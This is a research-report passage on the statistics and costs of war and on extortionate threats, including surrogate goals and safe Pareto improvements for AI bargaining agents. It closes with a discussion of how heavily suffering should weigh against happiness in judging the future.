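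A few enormous wars do so much of the damage that an average war is a poor guide to the total loss. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, in an analysis Clauset first published in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). The smallest caused 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, and the largest, the Second World War, caused 16.6 million.

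Above about 7,000 deaths, the sizes of these wars are consistent with a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in size makes wars rarer by the same factor. Clauset estimates an exponent of 1.53, which implies that about 30 percent of the wars that reach a given death toll also reach ten times that toll. Each tenfold range of sizes therefore adds about three times as many expected deaths as the range below it.

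Clauset illustrates this with people's heights. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone who measured only a thousand of them would probably get the average badly wrong.

For the same reason, a few peaceful decades aren't good evidence that great wars have become less likely. When Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changes, most contained a stretch at least as calm as the years from 1940 to 2003. In this model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43 percent per century. The present calm would have to last about another hundred years to show convincingly that the risk has fallen.

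Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, went back much further, compiling 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians where historians had counted them. They estimate that the Second World War killed 73 million people, compared with Clauset's figure of 16.6 million battle deaths. The two counts come from different sources, but they suggest that more than three-quarters of the people who died weren't killed in battle. Economic data on trading partners don't measure this kind of harm to bystanders.

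A standard statistical fit to Cirillo and Taleb's data implies an infinite average death toll, because very large conflicts are common enough in the data. Since a war can't kill more people than are alive, they refitted the data with the world's population, then 7.2 billion, as an upper limit. They also scaled past deaths up to today's population. Among conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths after scaling, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths, and they estimate that the true average is 36.9 million.

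Ancient death tolls are very uncertain. Historians often put the toll of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at 13 million, but Cirillo and Taleb think this could be ten times too high. But their main result held up well when they randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts.

The gap between the two averages comes from the possibility of wars larger than any on record. According to Cirillo and Taleb, the worst conflict in history, the collapse of China into the Three Kingdoms, killed no more than 19 percent of the people alive at the time. Anyone estimating the chance of a war that destroys nearly everything therefore has to extrapolate from smaller ones, so two people who agree about every war in the data could still disagree by a factor of a hundred about the chance of extinction.

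### Permanent loss

The wars in these data all left survivors who could rebuild. A war that ended civilisation would also take away everything that would have come later. Suppose that civilisation would otherwise last for a million years and produce one unit of value a year. If the entire world suffered the economic losses of an average war zone, it would lose about 0.6 units. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 100 units. Anyone who expects a long future should therefore care far more about whether a war could end civilisation than about the cost of repairing the damage.

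A long future also increases the loss from some missed deals. If a failure to agree made every later year 1 percent worse, the total loss in this example would be 10,000 units, a hundred times the loss from the small risk of extinction. The important factor is how long each failure lasts. Computers might sit idle for a month, whereas a bad division of the solar system between two AI agents could last for a very long time.

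A war between AI agents also need not leave an empty world, even if it kills every person, because the winner would survive and could use the remaining resources. For someone who sees no value in the winner's goals, the loss depends on what the agents would have done in peace. If they would have used most of those resources for the same goals anyway, the loss is much less than the entire future. For this person, L is the value of whatever people would have kept, which could be anything from a small reserve to most of the galaxy.

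Competition in space could also waste resources permanently, because rivals racing to claim distant stars would burn energy and matter that they can't get back. By the contest formula, a hundred equal rivals would burn 99 percent of the prize's value, and agreeing on borders could save nearly all of it. The formula may exaggerate, because agents that start with one solar system can't spend most of a galaxy's resources on a race before they have them. But they could use each star they reach as fuel for reaching the next, which would use up part of the prize. The race could happen without any fighting, in which case the waste would count under this report's definitions as a forgone gain from cooperation, not as a loss from conflict.

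### Would AI make war costlier or cheaper?

The contest model applies most easily to AI agents because it doesn't require the rivals to be human. But it does require that they can't make enforceable deals, and AI agents might be better at making them than states are. The economic estimates apply less well, because they describe how human societies recover from invasion, and an economy of machines could rebuild much faster or much more slowly. The size distribution comes from two centuries of war between states, and wars between AI agents might not follow it.

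One reason to expect wars between AI agents to be more destructive is that they could reach everyone. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas people now have the technology and connections to kill everyone. AI agents could be even more closely connected and could invent more powerful weapons. They might also fight faster than people can follow, so a local clash could spread before anyone could stop it.

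However, Clauset's data run from the age of muskets to the age of nuclear missiles, and he found no clear change in how often large wars occur or how large they get. If better weapons reliably made wars deadlier, one might expect a trend. But this is weak evidence that new weapons make no difference, because the data don't include a nuclear war, the case people worry about most, and the current calm would have to last another century before we could tell from the data that the world had become safer.

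Another worry is that AI will give attackers an advantage over defenders. *Economics of Conflict* includes a version of the contest model in which one side is more likely to win when both are equally armed. If that side's chance of winning an equal fight is φ, and m is 1, the two sides together use up 2φ(1 − φ) of the prize. That is half the prize when φ is 0.5 but only 18 percent when φ is 0.9, whether the advantage belongs to the attacker or the defender, because both sides gain less from adding weapons when one of them will probably win anyway. An advantage for attackers could therefore reduce what rivals spend on fighting. It would still be dangerous, since the attacker may destroy more of what the defender has and is more tempted to strike first.

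AI wars could also be short, and an agent that disables its rival in an afternoon has little time to destroy anything else. But evidence from human wars gives only limited support to the hope that short wars do less damage. When Federle and colleagues compared wars of similar intensity, they found no systematic difference between the economic aftermath of wars that lasted up to three years and that of longer ones. A short war would be much less destructive if one side won quickly with few casualties, but not if the fighting did three years' worth of damage in a day.

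If machines do the fighting, fewer soldiers need to die. That would be a large benefit and the most important one, but it is less clear that using machines would save resources. In the contest model, if the price of a drone halves, each side buys twice as many, and two equal rivals together still spend half the value of the prize. In human wars, the capital stock in the war zone falls by just over 4 percent within eight years, partly because investment falls. Output falls much further and sooner, largely because the economy becomes less productive, so replacing broken equipment isn't the main economic problem. AI agents that could restore themselves from backups might avoid some of this disruption, but not if they depended on a few chip factories that their rivals had destroyed.

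Advanced AI may also change what wars are fought over. Much of a rich country's wealth now depends on what its people know and do, which an invader can easily ruin but hardly steal. If machines did nearly all the work, most of the value would be in land, energy and minerals. A conqueror could take these almost undamaged and run them with copies of its own AI systems. Such a war might destroy very little of what the agents value. But the people who lived on the land could lose everything, so L could still be close to its limit for anyone who cares about them.

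## How carried-out threats create harm

The prospect of harm makes the target of a threat give in, so a threatener looks for whatever the target most wants to avoid. By contrast, an army that wants a country's mines may kill the people who live near them, but it gains nothing from their suffering itself. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill give an example of a threat in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether groups with different values could trade their way to a very good future. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she can extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat a great many animals.

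Alice can even breed animals to mistreat them. Bob considers that worse than an empty world, so the cap on losses from destruction doesn't apply. If he values peace without a deal at 100 points and an empty world at zero, he loses 1,100 points when an executed threat leaves him at −1,000. The size of his loss depends on how many resources Alice puts into the harm and how much harm each unit can do.

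Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob likes, or to stop doing something that benefits him. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about these threats, because threatening a specific harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources. Threats to withhold a large benefit are a partial exception, because people today have fewer legal remedies against them.

### From commitment to execution

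Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a more ordinary threat. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. To make the threat believable, she has to commit to it before making her demand, perhaps by giving the money to a software agent that will buy the advertisements automatically if Bob stays.

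At that point the advertisements do Alice no good (assuming they don't bring her customers). Bob is still in the market and her $100 is gone. If she could still choose, she would keep the money, but if Bob expected that, he would ignore the threat. So she commits in advance, which makes the threat more persuasive but forces her to carry it out if Bob doesn't give in. AI agents may find this easier than people do. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill suggests that some groups could modify or bind themselves so that, unless other groups hand over resources, they will produce things those groups regard as bad.

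It can be rational to make a threat that may have to be carried out. Suppose Bob's departure is worth $1,000 to Alice, and carrying out her threat means buying $100 of advertisements. If Bob gives in with probability q, her average gain is 1,000q − 100(1 − q) dollars, which is positive whenever q is above 1/11. She can therefore profit from a long series of such threats even if nearly ten out of eleven targets refuse and she carries out the threat each time. If carrying it out cost her $1,000, more than half of the targets would have to give in. The less a threatener loses by inflicting a harm, the more refusals she can face and still profit, so the worst case is a harm that is terrible for the target but takes little from the threatener.

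Bob may have good reasons to refuse even if he believes Alice's threat. Paying once could attract other extortionists, so he might adopt a policy of never paying. That policy protects him if Alice learns of it before she commits to carrying out the threat, but if she learns of it afterwards, she carries it out and he gets the advertisements.

### Size and probability

The expected harm from a threat is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that someone carries out the threat. A threat of 100 units with a 1 percent chance of being carried out has an expected harm of 1 unit. A threat of 10,000 units with a 0.1 percent chance has an expected harm of 10. In one of the earlier examples, the average loss from missed deals was 3 points. If the units are the same, the smaller threat adds less than 3 to the expected shortfall and the larger one adds more.

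These numbers are only illustrations, and small errors in the probabilities compound. A threat is carried out only if someone makes it, the target refuses, and the threatener follows through. If each step has a 10 percent chance given the ones before it, the overall chance is 0.1 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance, the overall chance is 0.8 percent, and the expected harm is eight times as large.

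There is a decent case that threateners will show restraint. They would rather the target comply, carrying out the threat hurts them too, and they need to threaten only enough harm to outweigh the demand. If Bob would lose 5 units by giving in and is sure that Alice will follow through, a threat of 6 units is enough. If he thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that she will, she needs to threaten more than 50. But if he is right about the 10 percent, he loses only 6 units on average by refusing a 60-unit threat. So when Bob refuses a threat that is just large enough to work, the expected harm is only slightly above the value of what Alice demanded. She can't demand more than he has, so the expected harm from threats like this is again subject to a limit close to the cap on destruction.

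This result depends on Bob judging Alice's resolve correctly. If he thinks the chance of execution is 10 percent when she has made it certain, he loses all 60 units by refusing the 60-unit threat, twelve times what she asked for. The result also depends on Alice choosing the smallest threat that works. If she is confident that Bob will give in, she expects never to carry out the threat, so a larger one seems safer and no worse for her. Overconfident threateners will therefore tend to make threats that are much too large, and they are also the ones who will be surprised by a refusal.

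Sometimes the target refuses a threat without weighing the consequences. Bob's agent may have a fixed rule never to give in, and Alice's agent a fixed rule always to follow through, because each adopted its rule before seeing the other's. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda on safe Pareto improvements explains why agents might not agree to drop their rules when they meet opposing ones, even though this could prevent the conflict. A rival who can see that a commitment will lapse when faced with a high demand has a reason to make such a demand.

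Threatening more targets can also increase the expected harm. Alice may benefit from carrying out a failed threat against one of a thousand targets, because it shows the other 999 that she means it, whereas with a single target she would only lose by doing so. More threats also create more chances for one to be carried out. If each threat would cause 10,000 units of harm and has a 0.1 percent chance of execution, the expected harm is 10 units for one threat and 10,000 units for a thousand, of which one would be carried out on average.

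Restraint also depends on the threatener disliking having to carry out the threat. For a spiteful agent of the kind Clifton worries about, the target's suffering would partly offset the downside of carrying it out, so the agent would be willing to make threats with a lower chance of compliance. If it valued the suffering enough, it would harm the target even if the target complied.

The case for restraint is convincing for most threats, since there is good reason to doubt that advanced agents would routinely inflict enormous harm over small demands. But most of the expected harm could come from a few threats in which someone misjudged the other side or made an inflexible commitment, and the argument gives very little basis for estimating how large those threats would be.

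### Threats among groups with different values

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that trade and compromise are the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its potential, but they see threats as a serious danger. They argue that even a small risk that threats are carried out can easily reduce the expected value of a world in which many groups with different values bargain. Bad things may matter more morally than good things of the same size, and some may take far fewer resources to create than any good that would compensate for them.

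MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the volume that includes the essay, gives an example in a note. Suppose that executed threats use up 1 percent of all resources. If good and bad weigh equally, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value, one because those resources do no good and another because they do harm. If bad weighs 100 times as much as good, the future is worse than nothing. In general, if threats use a fraction f of resources and each unit of resources spent on harm counts w times as much as a unit spent on good, the value of the future is

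1 − f(1 + w)

as a share of what it would have been. With equal weights, a quarter of all resources would have to go into executed threats before half the value was lost.

The 1 percent is a supposition, and the essay doesn't estimate how likely it is. If there were only a 1 percent chance that groups would use 1 percent of their resources this way, the expected loss at equal weights would be 0.02 percentage points. For the expected value to fall to zero, harm would have to count about 10,000 times as much as good. Small risks therefore consume much of the value only if w is very large or if threats use up a large share of resources when they occur. In the introduction to *Better Futures*, MacAskill expects that people will create bad things less often than they will pass up chances to create good ones.

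Extortion can also do damage when no threat is carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with the best moral views may be less willing than others to make threats, and could lose most of their resources by giving in to them. If Bob gives in to Alice, their total resources stay the same, but anyone who shares Bob's values will see a large loss, because Alice will spend the resources on things he thinks worthless. This report counts such a loss as neither a missed agreement nor a conflict, because the two sides have settled, though on terms that leave Bob worse off than if they had left each other alone. Counting only the threats that are carried out therefore understates how much threats harm the people who give in to them.

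Laws might help, and most legal systems already treat threats of violence as crimes and recognise that people can sign contracts under duress. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that different groups would agree on a system that reliably prevented the worst threats, or that such a system would be stable. Threats are also hard to define objectively. For example, Bob may lawfully tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if his sadness would distress her. They conclude that people should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if this requires sacrifices.

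They acknowledge that this rests on little research. They say very little has been written publicly about threats, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely, which makes researchers reluctant to publish. They also say they haven't looked into the issue closely. Their note on existing work lists two pieces, the preface to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda and a proposal by Tobias Baumann for making executed threats harmless.

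### Surrogate goals

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests giving an agent an extra goal that doesn't otherwise matter. His example is an agent that wants money but cares even more about staying alive. It adopts the goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill the agent. If the agent refuses, the extortionist may make the sphere, but nobody dies.

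In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as he would about her spending $100 on negative advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She has the same chance of driving Bob out of the market as before, and following through costs her the same. But if the advertisements would have lost Bob $500 in sales, a failed threat now costs the two of them $100 in total rather than $600.

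Alice must believe that the agent really has the new goal, or she will threaten the old one. Baumann points out that once an agent cares about platinum spheres, it has a strong reason to keep quiet about them, so it is easier to announce the change before making it. AI developers could also build the goal in from the start, and a threatener that can faithfully simulate the agent could check whether it has the goal.

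The new threat also has to be about as attractive to the threatener as the old one. The agent will face more extortion if spheres are much easier to make than murders are to get away with. If spheres are much harder to make, threateners lose out and may punish the agent for adopting the goal by harming what it originally cared about. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) explains that it is hard to make the two threats equally attractive because the threatener may be the only one who knows how bad carrying out each threat would be for it, for example through damage to its reputation or the reactions of third parties.

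Even if the two threats are perfectly balanced, a threatener who is indifferent between them might still choose the harmful one. To prevent this, the agent could care slightly more about the surrogate, as the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes, or give in slightly less often to threats against its original goal. Oesterheld and colleagues note that under the second option, if Alice is too incompetent to notice the surrogate, Bob's agent will resist a real threat more than he would have wanted.

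Surrogate goals are harder to use when many agents share the same concern. Baumann imagines relatives who all want the same person to live but have each adopted a different surrogate goal. A death threat puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make the sphere that one relative wants to prevent puts pressure only on that relative, so an extortionist may prefer the death threat. Threats to create suffering could raise the same problem, since many agents may care about preventing suffering. Their surrogate goals would need to overlap in the same way as their original concerns, and Baumann considers agreeing on such goals a difficult coordination problem.

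Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally severe threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in equally often to both. Instructing the model to adopt the goal worked much less well than fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples. In a third method, the model detected a money-burning threat, translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals. This matched responses about as well as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The results are encouraging about whether targets can adopt surrogate goals, but because the threats were scripted, they can't show whether real threateners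 would switch to the harmless threat.

Surrogate goals do not make extortion less profitable. If an agent's surrogate goal is to prevent the creation of a certain sphere, it will pay an extortionist as much to prevent the sphere as it would have paid to save its life.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the general idea with an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. Each leaves the decision to a representative whose judgment it trusts more than its own. If both representatives send an army to demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

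The countries can do better without deciding who should get the desert. They order their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The table shows the payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

| | With armies | Without armies, as the representatives must score it | Without armies, what the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
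| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers in both games, so they should bargain in the same way. If they would have agreed on a peaceful division with armies, they agree on the same one without them. If they would have gone to war, each country gets 1 instead of −3. Suppose each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium. The original game then ends in war one time in sixteen, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75, compared with 1 in the new game. Neither country needs to know these probabilities to see that the new game leaves it no worse off.

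Each country must be able to see and rely on the other's instructions, and must make its own instructions conditional on them. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is questionable because a representative who knows that no one will really die may find it hard to bargain as if people might.

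A suitable harmless outcome must also exist. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study a game of Chicken in which two players who both refuse to swerve get −9 each, while every other outcome is worth 6 to the pair. No safe improvement is possible, even if the players can pay each other. Making only the crash less bad would make refusing to swerve more attractive, and the players can't raise the other payoffs to compensate because no outcome is worth more than 6 to the pair. If one player also has an option to concede that brings the pair's total to 8, the players can use the extra value to raise the payoffs while keeping the incentives in proportion. They then get −2 each instead of −9 when both refuse to swerve, which is still the worst outcome in the game.

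Another proposed solution for the original game is to sell the benefit of avoiding the crash to an outsider, who pays the players in advance. In return, the players agree to swerve whenever they would have crashed and to give the outsider the 24 units they save. This leaves them as badly off as if they had crashed, so their incentives don't change, but they keep the advance payment. If each player would dare one time in six, a fair price is two-thirds of a unit. However, it may be hard to find a neutral investor for a conflict that could destroy everyone.

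Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable than under earlier methods, but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use. Because the payoffs were random rather than drawn from real disputes, the results don't measure how often any of these methods would prevent a catastrophe.

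That disagreement is a serious problem because two agents who insist on different improvements may still fight. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for AI agents that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. One time slot is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, and another slot reverses these values. Each assistant is confident that the other will yield, so each insists on its employer's favourite slot, and the meeting doesn't happen.

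The solution is to write programs that first work out what would happen without renegotiation. If the result is wasteful, each program lists the better outcomes it would accept, and the programs choose one on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent will prefer a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome. Here that payoff is 1, which each employer would have got by letting the other choose the slot. If the guarantee held for threats, an agent that refused one would end up no worse off than if it had conceded completely. Complete concession could still be a severe loss, but the guarantee would rule out the sort of harm that makes executed threats worse than destruction.

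The proof assumes that the agents commit independently, can read each other's programs precisely, and are certain that the others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to relax or better understand these conditions. It has also found a possible flaw in one version of the algorithm, which offers a fallback so freely that a rival has little to lose by bargaining harder.

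If conflict becomes less harmful to them, agents may demand more and fail to agree more often, just as insured people may take more risks. To address this, the Center proposes that an agent make the same demands as it would if its counterpart had declined to join the arrangement, so that the counterpart loses nothing by joining. Whether this requirement is strict enough remains an open question.

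Making executed threats less harmful could reduce expected harm even if more bargains failed. If an arrangement cut the harm of an executed threat from 10,000 units to 100 but raised the chance of execution from 0.1 to 1 percent, the expected harm would fall from 10 units to 1. The chance would have to reach 10 percent to cancel the benefit. But each additional failed bargain would also forfeit the gains from a deal, so the agents could end up losing more from missed cooperation than from threats.

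## How much a bad outcome weighs against a good one

If carrying out threats uses up a fraction f of all resources, the future loses a share f(1 + w) of its value, where w is the weight of a unit of resources spent on harm relative to a unit spent on good. Net value falls to zero when f reaches 1/(1 + w), so the break-even point depends only on w.

| w | Share of resources that halves the value | Share that brings it to zero |
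|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% |

If threats use up a fraction f of resources, and a bad outcome weighs w times as much as a good one of the same size, threats do more damage than a missed deal when f(1 + w) is larger than the share of value the deal would have added. For example, threats that use up 0.1 percent of resources take away 0.2 percent of the value when w is 1 and about 10 percent when w is 100. Missing a deal worth 5 percent is therefore a larger loss than the threats when w is 1, but not when w is 100.

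We could find a person's w by asking what share of the resources in an otherwise excellent future could go to the worst torture before they preferred an empty universe. If their limit is 2 percent, their w is 49.

Two people can give the same answer for different reasons. One may think that suffering matters more than happiness, and the other that a given amount of energy can produce more suffering than happiness. If the energy that makes one unit of happiness could make ten units of suffering, and each unit of suffering counts three times as much, w is 30. Engineering evidence could disprove only the ten, because the three is a moral judgment. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* separates a person's moral exchange rate between good and bad from their forecast of how much of each the future will contain. That forecast also covers how often anyone chooses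 to do harm, which this report counts as part of f.

### Whether suffering matters more than happiness

Classical utilitarians hold that a given amount of pain is as bad as the same amount of pleasure is good, so for them any w above 1 has to come from facts about resources. Suffering-focused views give suffering more weight than pleasure. A mild version might count one unit of pain as heavily as three units of pleasure, while the strictest versions hold that no amount of pleasure can make up for some kinds of pain.

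The natural argument for weighing good and bad outcomes equally is that pleasure and pain belong on one scale. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen defends this idea in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, treating them as opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. If he is right, moving a person from −5 to −4 could be as large a change as moving them from 4 to 5, and anyone who cares more about one of these changes needs a further reason. They may well have one, since changes of the same size needn't matter equally.

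In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022), Magnus Vinding argues that suffering is morally urgent, but that the absence of happiness isn't a problem for anyone, so failing to create happiness is like a crime without a victim. Many forgone gains from cooperation are absences of this kind. If two AI agents fail to agree on how to settle an empty galaxy, nobody there misses anything, whereas carrying out a threat to create suffering has victims.

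Vinding also objects that equal weight would in theory make it right to torture some beings for the pleasure of others, if there were enough pleasure. Defenders of equal weight usually reply that nobody should do this in practice or that the case is unrealistic. But Vinding thinks people face a similar trade-off whenever they choose between preventing extreme suffering and creating new happy beings. Philosophers call a related problem the Very Repugnant Conclusion. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's description, a world with billions of beings in extreme suffering would count as good if it also contained enough mildly happy ones. A future that spends 1 percent of its resources on torture and the rest on mild happiness could be such a world.

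In *The weight of suffering* (2022), Andreas Mogensen examines an argument for the much stronger conclusion that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can compensate for it. One premise is that a large enough group of people in terrible agony is worse than any number of people whose lives are only just not worth living. Another is that adding happy people makes the world worse if enough lives that aren't worth living come with them. So for any number of happy people, adding them along with enough barely bad lives is worse than adding no one. Replacing the barely bad lives with the group in agony makes the addition worse still, so no number of happy people can make up for the agony.

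The argument also needs structural assumptions, such as that if one group is worse than another, it stays worse when the same happy people are added to both. Classical utilitarians accept that enough barely bad lives outweigh any happy population. They reject the premise about agony because they think enough small harms are worse than any given amount of agony. Mogensen leaves the matter open. Vinding notes in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's “The weight of suffering”* that Mogensen explores ways to reject the conclusion.

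If the conclusion is true, w is infinite for the worst suffering, and a future with enough of it is worse than nothing, whatever else it contains. The standard objection to such views, raised by R. N. Smart in 1958, is that they seem to recommend destroying the world. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), says that mainstream philosophers dismiss negative utilitarianism, the family of views that put reducing suffering first. But the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who also criticizes these views, acknowledges that many of the common objections have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, as the Center for Reducing Suffering points out in a reply to him. For instance, a classical utilitarian would have to approve of painlessly killing everyone if happier beings replaced them.

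Smart's objection also matters for the asymmetry claim, because someone who would prefer an empty universe to the future they expect can't count a quick war of annihilation as a loss. On the strictest views, the claim may therefore hold for executed threats but not for the wars most people fear.

Ordinary people seem to agree with the milder suffering-focused views. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2024) ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who on average gave suffering more weight than happiness. This is some evidence that w is above 1, unless the intuition has a cause unrelated to what matters.

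### Whether suffering takes fewer resources to create

Evolution may have made the most intense human pains stronger than the most intense pleasures. Carl Shulman points out in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) that an animal loses far more reproductive success by dying than it gains from a single sex act, so the pain of a deadly injury may be stronger than the pleasure of an orgasm in humans. Designers of artificial minds wouldn't have to copy this imbalance and might create pleasures far more intense than any human has felt.

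Shulman imagines computer hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he calls hedonium, and hardware that does the same for pain, which he calls dolorium. By default, he expects the two to be equally efficient. To the extent that pleasure and pain involve conscious reflection, memory and decision-making, he expects them to make similar demands on the hardware. If the two are equally efficient, the empirical part of w would be 1.

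Gwern, a commenter on the essay, replied that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that pleasure is hard to induce while stimulating a few nerves causes horrific pain. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to bodily damage and artificial minds needn't have the same wiring. This is a good answer about what is physically possible, but it leaves open what anyone will learn to build first. Simon Knutsson (2017) notes that Shulman's comparison leaves out the difficulty of creating the hardware, which may be lower for pain. Someone who needs a credible threat soon would care more about that difficulty than about the ultimate limits of efficiency.

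Knutsson's main objection is that nobody has defined a unit of pleasure or pain. He asks the reader to compare the energy needed for one unit of fear with the energy needed for one unit of pride, a comparison that has no clear meaning unless the units are defined. One proposal defines a unit as the smallest difference a subject can notice, but a machine might notice an enormous number of such differences without seeming to suffer very much.

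Benthamite, who makes videos about effective altruism, suggests a way round a similar objection from Ord. One unit of happiness would be the happiest brain that could be built from a certain number of particles, and one unit of suffering would be the brain that suffers most, built from the same number. This makes the empirical part of w equal to 1 by definition, so the only disagreement left is the moral one about how many of the happiest brains would make up for one of the most miserable. Knutsson's objection is therefore more of a problem for splitting w into two parts than for the break-even table, which needs only the combined figure.

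Vinding isn't convinced that the evolutionary story supports equal weight. He grants that evolution may have skewed our feelings, but thinks it may also have biased us strongly towards existence, which would make us too ready to believe that happiness can compensate for suffering. People haven't experienced the worst possible suffering either, so their ignorance doesn't clearly favour symmetry. He adds that disproportionately intense suffering seems to have helped animals compete and could be useful again if artificial minds compete. Shulman's argument weakens the case for a high w that rests on intuition alone, but it doesn't affect Vinding's point about urgency.

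Even if Shulman is right about hedonium and dolorium, w may also be high for another empirical reason, because most resources may go to neither. Threateners pick what their target hates most, while ordinary spending may produce much less happiness than the best use. If ordinary uses produce a hundredth as much happiness as hedonium, w is 100 even for a classical utilitarian, and threats that used up 1 percent of resources would cancel all the value.

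But the assumption of inefficient spending increases the gains from cooperation as well as the losses from threats. A deal that moved 2 percent of resources from ordinary uses to hedonium would almost triple the value of that future, a gain nearly twice as large as the loss from the threats.

Another of Shulman's commenters suggested that futures with a lot of hedonium may also have more dolorium, because rivals have the most reason to threaten vast suffering when powerful groups care about happiness. Someone asked in reply whether such threats would be more common than promises of great pleasure, and nobody in the thread had an answer.

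### Ceilings, floors and the order of subtraction

The discussion so far has assumed that doubling the amount of good doubles its value. In their Forethought essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider views on which value has limits. They ask whether a future with a small but meaningful share of executed threats could still be "mostly great", meaning worth more than half as much as the best future humanity could achieve, on a scale where extinction is worth zero.

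On a view that is unbounded above, a second flourishing galaxy adds as much value as the first. A view that is bounded above caps total value, so one flourishing solar system might already achieve most of what matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain the appeal of a cap in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a companion essay. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed utopia in our solar system, a conclusion many people find fanatical.

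The ceiling makes a practical difference only if it applies to the value humanity adds. The universe may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, and our contribution would be tiny next to their total. If the ceiling applied to the value of everything, each of our galaxies would therefore add nearly the same small amount, as it would with no ceiling.

A view may also have a floor, beyond which more suffering makes the world no worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill find floors implausible, because it seems one could always make a dystopia twice as bad by making it much bigger.

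Views also differ in whether they subtract bad from good before or after applying these limits. Suppose that x units of good are worth x/(1 + x), which approaches 1 as x grows, and that x units of bad are worth minus the same amount. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a world with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a world with 5 units of good and nothing bad. Joint aggregation subtracts first, so the mixed world has 9 net units, worth 0.90, and is better than the purely good world, which is worth 0.83. Separate aggregation applies the limits first, so the mixed world is worth only 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and is worse than the purely good one.

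The table applies this function to a civilisation with a million star systems that uses 1 percent of them to carry out threats. One star system is one unit, and a future without threats is worth 1 (to the nearest hundredth) on every view. On views with no floor, each unit of bad subtracts 1, counting all the bad if good and bad are aggregated separately and only the net bad otherwise.

| View | Value when w = 1 | Value when w = 100 |
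|---|---|---|
| Unbounded above and below | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Ceiling and floor, joint aggregation | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Ceiling but no floor, joint aggregation | 1.00 | −10,000 |
| Ceiling and floor, separate aggregation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ceiling but no floor, separate aggregation | −9,999 | −999,999 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach similar verdicts without choosing a specific function. If value has a ceiling, they think a mostly great future is likely under joint aggregation, unless bads weigh heavily against goods, but unlikely under separate aggregation. In that second case, if the floor is at least as far from zero as the ceiling, a large civilisation will probably reach both limits, and its total value will be zero at most. If there is no floor, or a much deeper one, the future probably has negative value.

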